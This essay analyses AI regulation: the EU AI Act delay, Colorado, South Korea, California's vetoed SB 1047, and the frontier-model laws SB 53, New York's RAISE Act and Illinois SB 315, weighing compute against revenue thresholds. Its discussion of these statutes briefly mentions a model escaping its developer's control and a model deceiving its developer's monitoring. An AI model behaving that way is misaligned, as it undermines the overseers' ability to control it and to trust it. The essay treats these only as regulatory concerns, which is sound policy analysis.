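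The start-up's duties are also easier to define. For example, it can measure accuracy by comparing its rankings with experienced recruiters' decisions, although those may be biased too. A single accuracy requirement is harder to define for a model that writes poems, fixes code and answers medical questions.

The chat model's developer could sell employers access to it as a general assistant, and if it is also good at ranking CVs, some of them would use it for hiring. The start-up would then face a competitor with far more money and far fewer duties. Training the chat model with more than 10^25 FLOP wouldn't change this much, because Article 55 would require its developer to deal with systemic risks but not to show that the model ranks applicants accurately.

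The EU has postponed the high-risk duties in the table, so the start-up does not have to meet them yet. The chat model's developer already has to meet its own duties.

### The postponement

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It delays duties on the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties on AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

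The main reason was that companies lacked the guidance they needed. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties began, but it released only a draft, on 19 May. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and technical standards were missing. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a European Parliament committee in January that the extra time would give companies legal certainty. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the standards will set out how a provider can comply.

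There is good reason for some delay, because a five-person company can't easily show that its system is accurate enough if nobody has told it how to measure accuracy. But the Commission was partly responsible for that lack of guidance, and the delay harms job applicants and borrowers, who had no part in causing the problem.

The EU could have copied its approach to general-purpose models and imposed legal duties a year before enforcing them. Providers of hiring systems would then have had to start testing in August 2026, but would not have faced fines straight away. This would have been harder to organise than it was for general-purpose models, because many more companies make or use hiring systems than train large models, and many of them are small. That might justify a longer period without fines, but it is a weaker reason for having no duties at all.

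People affected by these systems have some protection in the meantime. The Act has banned practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, and the amendment added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which takes effect in December 2026. Data protection law also applies. The Dutch data protection authority used it to impose its fine, though only after the harm was done. *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) shows that in February 2026 the authority was still assessing the tax authority's plan for testing its selection tools.

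### Colorado's retreat and South Korea's combined law

Colorado went further and repealed its rules before they took effect. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, would have required organisations to manage the risks of such systems and take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

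Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. An organisation using one must tell people beforehand, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language, let people correct wrong information and offer meaningful human review. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* describes this as a move from duties on the system to duties at the point of decision.

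Colorado's new AI law should take effect on 1 January 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could also delay it. Colorado probably replaced its earlier AI law partly because of pressure from the federal government, which had ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

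Rights like these would have helped the Dutch parents a great deal. The tax authority often didn't answer when they asked what was wrong with their applications, and a plain explanation with a chance to correct mistakes might have spared many of them years of debt. But an explanation of one decision doesn't show whether the system treats foreigners worse on average. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find that out, which was more likely to happen under Colorado's 2024 law.

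South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, covers both powerful models and high-impact uses. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that Article 32 requires safety measures for high-performance systems, while Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact ones, such as those for hiring or loan decisions. A system that belongs to both groups must meet both sets of requirements. According to AlgeriaTech News, the threshold for a high-performance system is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's upper-tier threshold.

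Critics have called the Korean law both too broad and too weak. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank that favours light regulation, objects that the law's definitions include ordinary tools and that its compute threshold is crude. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government has put off any real consequences, and quotes officials who wanted an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

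The evidence so far supports the second complaint. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry in charge will generally not investigate or fine companies for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is very little for a company training a model with 10^26 FLOP. Still, the law shows that a legislature can regulate both uses and models without deciding which matters more.

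### Whether the two kinds of duty need ranking

Maldonado defends this kind of separation in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Frontier laws in the United States deal with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, while laws against discrimination and misuse of data depend on how people use a system rather than how a developer builds it. She thinks frontier laws would lose their focus if they also covered discrimination and data misuse, though the two kinds of law can refer to each other. If she is right, nobody needs to decide whether the CV-ranking start-up or the chat model's developer should have the stricter duties overall, because logs of hiring decisions address different harms from protections against weapons misuse or cyberattacks.

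The separation is less clear when an employer uses a general-purpose model for hiring. Suppose a software company builds a CV-ranking product on the chat model and sells it to employers. The product is high-risk because its intended purpose is hiring, so the software company will have all the duties in the middle column of the table once they apply. It can do much of the work these duties require without access to the model's weights. For instance, it can submit the same CVs under men's and women's names and see whether the rankings change.

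Splitting the product into parts wouldn't avoid the duties either. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat linked systems, including AI agents that work together, as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

Fixing a bias is harder than finding it. The software company can change its instructions to the model, adjust the rankings or buy a different model, but it can't retrain the one it has. If the developer updates the model, the company has to run its tests again because the earlier results may no longer be valid.

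An employer might also skip the software company and paste CVs into the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's developer didn't intend it for hiring, so under the draft guidelines the developer hasn't supplied a high-risk system. The employer may have created one, much like the teacher in Lenhart and colleagues' example, but a small firm with one vacancy is unlikely to realise this or to carry out a conformity assessment. Colorado's approach suits this case better because its duties depend on the decision rather than the developer's intent. The employer would have to tell applicants about the chatbot and offer a human review if it materially influenced the outcome.

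An employer with a few dozen applicants would struggle to detect a modest bias in a chatbot. If thousands of employers use the same chatbot, its developer could test for the bias once on behalf of all of them, but Article 53 of the EU AI Act doesn't require it to.

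## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the case for regulating uses

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, regardless of how customers used the models. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the bill was introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener and passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, largely because he thought it focused on the size of a model rather than the risks of using it. His veto message can be used to argue for looser rules for large models or stricter rules for small ones.

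### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power would cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Staff and data costs didn't count. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated both compute thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

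The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

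Before training started, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and have a way to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its precautions, how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The bill required the protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a version without trade secrets or dangerous details, and show the full text to the state's attorney general on request.

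Before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer couldn't have released the model or put it to such use. These duties would also have applied to a company that kept a model private but used it to write the company's own software. The bill had no general exemption for research, although a developer that only trained and evaluated a model would not have had to make this assessment.

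From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the bill, a narrower task than retesting the model. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents, such as theft of the model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The fines would have been small compared with the harms. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, a first fine could have reached $10 million, although a court could also have awarded damages. A court would have considered whether the developer took reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of similar developers, so a catastrophe would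 not have made the developer automatically liable.

According to Brookings, a late amendment requested by Anthropic let the attorney general sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text seems less restrictive, because it limits fines to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat but lists court orders separately, without that condition.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, and accepted that it might have to do so without Congress. But he objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wrote that the bill also ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk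 environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state should extend the duties to dangerous small models, but that is no reason to relax them for large ones. The bill was open to the criticism that it missed small models, because the state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million one. But the veto didn't regulate small models either, and Newsom could have signed the bill and asked for another to cover them. This argument justifies the veto only if the false sense of security would have done more harm than the duties would have done good, and he gave no evidence of that.

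The complaint about basic functions does support lighter duties for large models. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a model and sells it only inside a program that summarises emails. The bill would still have required a safety protocol, a means of shutdown and a yearly audit, a real burden for little benefit. It had no procedure like the EU's for arguing that a particular model didn't belong in the strict category.

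That case is unusual, though, because most developers of such models sell access for almost any purpose, and a model that can summarise emails for one customer may be able to write malicious code for another. The developer also wouldn't have needed a new protocol for every function, because the duties applied to the model as a whole. Newsom wrote about a large "system" performing basic functions, but the bill regulated models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that an unclear boundary between the two leads legislators to misallocate duties. Here, Newsom's wording makes the bill sound like a rule about everyday products, when it was mainly about how developers test and secure their models.

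Newsom's criteria are also poorly suited to the harms the bill targeted. They cover a bank that uses AI to approve loans, because it makes critical decisions with sensitive data, but not someone at home who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. That person is doing neither of those things and won't register as a high-risk user.

Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk environments, which would have relieved most developers of large models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, didn't believe that Newsom had found the bill too narrow, and thought lobbying and political calculation more likely explained the veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it.

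### The argument that rules should follow uses

Many critics of SB 1047 thought that no law should regulate a general-purpose technology itself. In Time, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, and that the motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it. He preferred rules against particular harmful applications, such as a US Senate bill on sexual deepfakes and federal guidance on fake product reviews.

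The analogy is weaker than it looks, because governments do restrict some general-purpose goods, such as ammonium nitrate fertiliser, when a few buyers use them to make bombs. SB 1047 also would have required developers only to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue more carefully that however well a developer trains its model, the model often lacks the facts it would need to tell a good use from a bad one. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to harmful websites. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the malicious part is the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Likewise, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about biology in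 general, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think most defences belong where attacks happen, such as in email scanners. They would also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with older models and other tools. They allow a few exceptions for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images.

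This argument is persuasive about what a model can be trained to refuse, but it doesn't show that testing models is pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside testers to find out what attackers could do with the best models, so that everyone else can prepare. A developer that discovers its model is good at hacking, and can't fix the problem, has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool, so it has a reason not to test thoroughly. SB 1047 would have left the testing to developers, with auditors checking only their compliance. That is a good criticism of the bill's method, but it supports stronger duties to test large models.

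The bill also partly adopted the idea of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. How much this exception matters depends on what models can do, and some early estimates are out of date. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models that find software flaws posed little marginal risk. An open model with the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, which is not open, would add far more risk than the models of 2024 did.

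The legal article *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) also favours rules about specific tasks, on the grounds that harm often arises when people use AI rather than while it is learning. But it makes an exception for national security, where it considers a legal definition of general-purpose models inevitable. Most of the critical harms in SB 1047 were national security threats, so someone could accept the article's argument and still support the bill.

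### Objections from universities and open-weight developers

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also runs an AI start-up, thought the bill would hurt people with less money and computing power than the large companies. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, Li (2024) objected that a developer can't predict every use of its model. She also thought the shutdown duty would discourage programmers from building on open models, for fear that someone might delete what they had downloaded. She believed students who study those models would suffer too. Academic models were below the bill's threshold in 2024, but she expected some to cross it if governments invested more in public research.

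Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, quotes their complaints about the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and the chilling effect on open releases. Other academics signed *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. They had differing views of the bill and its risks, but all wanted Newsom to sign it.

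Some objections no longer applied to the final text. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* criticised a draft that counted a dangerous ability even if the model gained it only after outside experts had modified it. The group, whose members include IBM and Meta, pointed out that modifications could add almost any ability. The final version replaced that test with a standard of reasonable care. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, answered Li's worry about shutdowns by noting that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. The final definition confirms this, so the bill would not have required anyone to delete a student's downloaded copy.

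Open-weight developers still faced a more serious problem, because the protocol had to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of a model's safeguards. Developers can't prevent that once the weights are public. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener thought the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without overburdening open models, and he cited the amendments that limited key requirements to models the developer controlled. But a cautious company might still have decided it couldn't publish the weights of a very capable model, and universities would then have lost the chance to study it.

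Bengio accepts that possibility. He describes an open model that people use on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images, even though its terms forbid this, and says nobody can now withdraw it. He wants a democratic process, not the most reckless or overconfident company, to decide when the benefits of releasing a model outweigh such risks.

The bill would probably have made a few of the most capable models less open, which would have been a loss for researchers. It would have affected the much larger number of models that cost less than $100 million to train only if their developers acted out of caution. A university that spent over $100 million on computing for one of the publicly funded models Li hoped for could create the same dangers as a company.

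### Testing in advance or punishing misuse afterwards

The usual reply to the argument about unforeseeable uses is that a developer doesn't need to foresee them all. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus pointed out that the bill covered only a few severe harms and required reasonable safeguards against them. A developer can't know who will attack a power station, but it can test whether the model can break into a copy of the station's control software. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that some precautions work best on the model and others on the finished product or the place where people use it, so a law shouldn't rule out either.

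The tests may not be good enough. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote in a letter that there were no standard tests for whether a system could cause a critical harm. She also complained that the bill made companies follow official guidance that didn't exist. The final text only told developers to consider such guidance, but they would still have had to guess what a court would count as reasonable care. The open-ended clause about harms of "comparable severity" would have made this harder.

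Poor tests are a good reason to be careful about punishing developers, but testing should continue because without it nobody would know whether a model was dangerous. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) describes the bill as remarkably light because it relied on companies' own assessments and required no licence.

Opponents could also point out that fraud, hacking and murder are already illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that prosecution should remain the main response to misuse, but doubts that it is enough. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue every case at the taxpayer's expense, while the developer might have little obligation to prevent the next 10,000. Prosecution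 is even less effective against a biological attack, because no sentence or compensation can undo mass casualties, and the attacker may be abroad or dead.

Ball also argues that rules about uses aren't necessarily the lighter option. Many of them require paperwork in advance, as Colorado's 2024 law would have done, rather than punishing harm after it happens, and they can spread this burden to companies throughout the economy. SB 1047 would have regulated a handful of developers, while detailed duties on every California business that uses AI for important decisions would have covered far more companies, most of them much smaller.

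He doesn't favour model thresholds either. Developers began to improve models through large amounts of extra training after the initial run, and many existing thresholds missed the resulting "reasoning" models even though they were plainly at the frontier. He would let government-supervised private bodies certify frontier companies that volunteer. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This gives developers a reason to take precautions, but a reckless company could stay out.

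### What the California Report recommended about scope

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill but found that evidence of some dangers had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

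The working group's main advice on scope was to choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If it is worried about cyberattacks, it could select models by how well they find software flaws, and if it is worried about society's dependence on a few models, it could count their users. The EU AI Act, for instance, lets officials consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

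Basing coverage on a duty's purpose isn't always practical, because a model's skills and number of users, unlike its training compute, become known only after training. A duty to handle training data carefully would be of little use if the developer learned only after training that it applied. Outsiders also need to check which companies are covered. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them, so when a company disclosed nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was breaking the rule or wasn't covered.

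For these reasons the working group advised against using compute thresholds alone, but it didn't reject them. They work best as an "initial filter", an easy way to find developers that may need closer scrutiny. Test results and actual use are better guides to risk, but experts haven't agreed on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. The group recommended that legislators make it possible to replace the measure itself, not just adjust the number. It had received more than 60 responses to its draft. The respondents who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all acknowledged serious flaws.

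A filter would address only one of Newsom's objections. The developer of the email summariser could pass a closer examination and avoid the strictest duties. But a small, dangerous model would never get that examination if compute alone triggered it, so the law would also need a test for dangerous capabilities.

The working group also warned against relying on ordinary measures of company size. A small company such as China's DeepSeek can develop an influential and possibly risky model, while a threshold based on headcount might cover a huge firm that works in another industry and is only experimenting with AI. California nevertheless included company revenue, alongside compute, in SB 53, the frontier law it passed three months later.

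## State laws in California, New York and Illinois that combine computing power with company size

California Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same basic design. Each law uses training compute to decide which models it covers and company revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. A company that trains a very large model but earns little has only a few light duties, and none of the three laws sets a fine for neglecting them.

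### From SB 1047 to three similar laws

Senator Wiener's SB 53 is much milder than his earlier bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties that applied before training and the fines based on the cost of computing. It also does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Instead, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and then do what they have published.

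Legislators weakened the bill further before they passed it. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing 18 days before Newsom signed the bill, lists the concessions to opponents. Legislators removed the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

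New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, whatever their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, once the legislature had agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier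 drafts.

Illinois brought the audits back with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that he signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. According to the Daily Herald, the House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

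Companies rarely support rules that would cost them much, so their support is some evidence that the duties are light for a large laboratory. Anthropic more or less conceded this when it supported SB 53, writing that the bill would formalise what it and its main competitors already did. But it also thought the law would have an effect, because without one, companies might cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete.

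### The compute test and the revenue test

All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper-tier threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the initial run. This partly answers Ball's complaint that older thresholds missed reasoning models, whose developers rely heavily on such training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a frontier model, though most of its duties begin only when it releases one.

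*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A large technology company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. But if the company holds only a minority stake in a start-up and doesn't control it, the company's revenue doesn't count toward the start-up's total.

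The heavier duties concern catastrophic risk, which the three laws define in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
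- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. As SB 1047 did, the definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model.

The thresholds may need to change, and the states deal with this differently. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. The department could suggest replacing compute or revenue with another measure, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favored. New York gives officials more power by letting a new office in its Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements by regulation,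 although the act itself fixes the thresholds.

### What each developer has to do

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the duties in Illinois's law also begin that day, and its safety framework and audit duties begin a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
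| Basic transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report of an imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Yes | No | Yes |
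| Published safety framework | Large developers only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments for each new model | Large developers only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement of ownership, and a share of the regulator's costs | Large developers only | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Large developers only | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
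| Maximum fine per violation | Large developers only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The basic transparency report, which could fit on one page, gives the developer's website and a contact method, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. This information doesn't help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in the report, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

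A large developer's main duty is to write a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

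None of the three laws sets a minimum standard for the framework. A company could decide that a model is dangerous only if it can design a whole biological weapon unaided, and would comply as long as it followed its own rule. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. Still, publication lets outsiders compare companies' frameworks, and a company with an unusually weak one would have to defend it.

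The three laws require developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or injury. The committee's analysis confirms that legislators deliberately limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft itself within 72 hours. That was a better rule, because officials could have warned likely targets before anyone used the stolen copy. The three laws do cover one kind of near miss. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

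California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on general employment law. So would an outside tester, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. Covered employees are well protected, however. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that whistleblowing contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for concerns and send monthly updates to the person who raised one.

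The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to employ or hire people with expertise in frontier model safety, and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. It must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

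This auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but not whether the framework is good. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. The audit is still worth having, because a state official can't otherwise tell whether the developer ran the tests in its framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 allows time to build auditing expertise, which suggests that there isn't enough yet.

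The fines are small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of annual revenue. The state laws count each violation separately, so a company that ignored several duties would pay more, but bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

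### Four companies put through the tests

Suppose a laboratory with $10 billion in revenue releases a model in March 2028 that it trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory exceeds both the computing power and revenue thresholds, so every duty in the table applies. By the release date, it must have published its framework and a full transparency report and filed ownership statements in New York and Illinois. It also needs an auditor that year. If its staff learn in May that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, they have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days to tell California. California's longer deadline helps little if the company operates in all three states. But the company can use much the same documents in each state, which reduces the work of complying with all three laws.

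A start-up with $30 million in revenue and $1.5 billion from investors that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it has to publish the one-page report. It must also report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. It doesn't need a framework, and nobody has to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

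If the start-up failed to report a critical incident, none of the three laws would let the attorney general fine it, because the fines apply only to large developers. A California employee could sue it for retaliation, but that wouldn't help the public learn about the incident. If the start-up's revenue passed $500 million in 2028, it would become a large developer at the beginning of 2029, and Illinois law would require it to have an auditor 90 days later. By then the model could have been on sale for a year or more.

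A pharmaceutical company with $40 billion in revenue would have no duties under these laws if it trained a model only to predict whether molecules are poisonous, even with 3 × 10^26 FLOP of compute. The model wouldn't be a foundation model, because it wouldn't be designed for general output and couldn't be adapted to a wide range of tasks. If the company used the same compute to train a general-purpose model to help its scientists, it would be a large frontier developer, and all its revenue from selling medicines would count toward the revenue threshold. The compute test largely addresses the California working group's worry about covering huge firms from other industries.

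Finally, a software company might download an open model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and use another 10^23 to adapt it for lawyers. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The software company has used a thousandth of that, so it has no duties under either state's law, even if its changes weaken the model's safeguards.

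The wording produces a stranger result when neither company reaches the threshold alone. If the original developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the second company adds 4 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 seems to make the result a frontier model, yet neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A frontier model would then be on the market in California and New York with nobody responsible for it. The Illinois definition is looser and might make the second company responsible for the total. SB 1047's rule on fine-tuning would not have covered this case, because the original model was below the bill's threshold.

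The industry groups CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also wanted SB 53 to be clearer about fine-tuning. They asked for a provision that the original developer isn't responsible for a model that unrelated companies have substantially modified, but the final law doesn't contain one.

### Whether company size is a good test

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The state laws partly follow this approach. They use a model to identify the developer but require a framework for the whole company. A company-wide framework makes sense for dangers that don't come from any one model, such as careless vetting of staff. Bank regulators likewise examine both individual loans and how the bank manages its risks.

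A company-size test is also harder to escape through technical progress. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute might fall below a compute threshold, but its revenue and research budget would stay the same. The state laws mostly lose this advantage because they apply the size test only to developers that first meet the compute threshold.

The revenue test is also meant to spare small companies. SB 53's findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the committee's analysis explains that the stricter duties apply to developers with more resources. A university spin-off with a dozen staff would struggle to write a framework, test for several kinds of catastrophe and send regular reports to three states.

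But a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to be short of money. SB 1047 paired that figure with a computing cost of $100 million in 2024. A start-up that can afford close to that much can also afford to test its model for dangerous capabilities. Revenue counts only what customers have paid, so it understates the resources of a company with rich investors and no product yet.

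The three industry groups also objected to the revenue test, arguing that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the working group's warning about small developers such as DeepSeek. The argument is sound, even though large companies would like their smaller rivals to share the burden. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that a new law may then be necessary. Waiting to pass that law is risky because one of those companies could publish its model's weights first.

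The best defense of the company-size thresholds is that large companies will probably be the first to develop a new dangerous capability, so governments would learn about it from those companies' risk assessments before smaller companies caught up. This is close to Toner and Fist's reason for concentrating on the most capable models, and it's a good reason to begin with large developers. But it doesn't explain why a small developer that has reached the same level should be exempt from looking for a known danger.

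A test based on spending would be better than one based on revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested threshold of $1 billion in annual spending would include the start-up above if it spent most of its $1.5 billion in one year. New York's original threshold of $100 million in computing costs would probably have covered it too. Neither threshold would cover a company that made a dangerous model cheaply, and the 10^26 compute threshold would also miss the company if its model took less compute.

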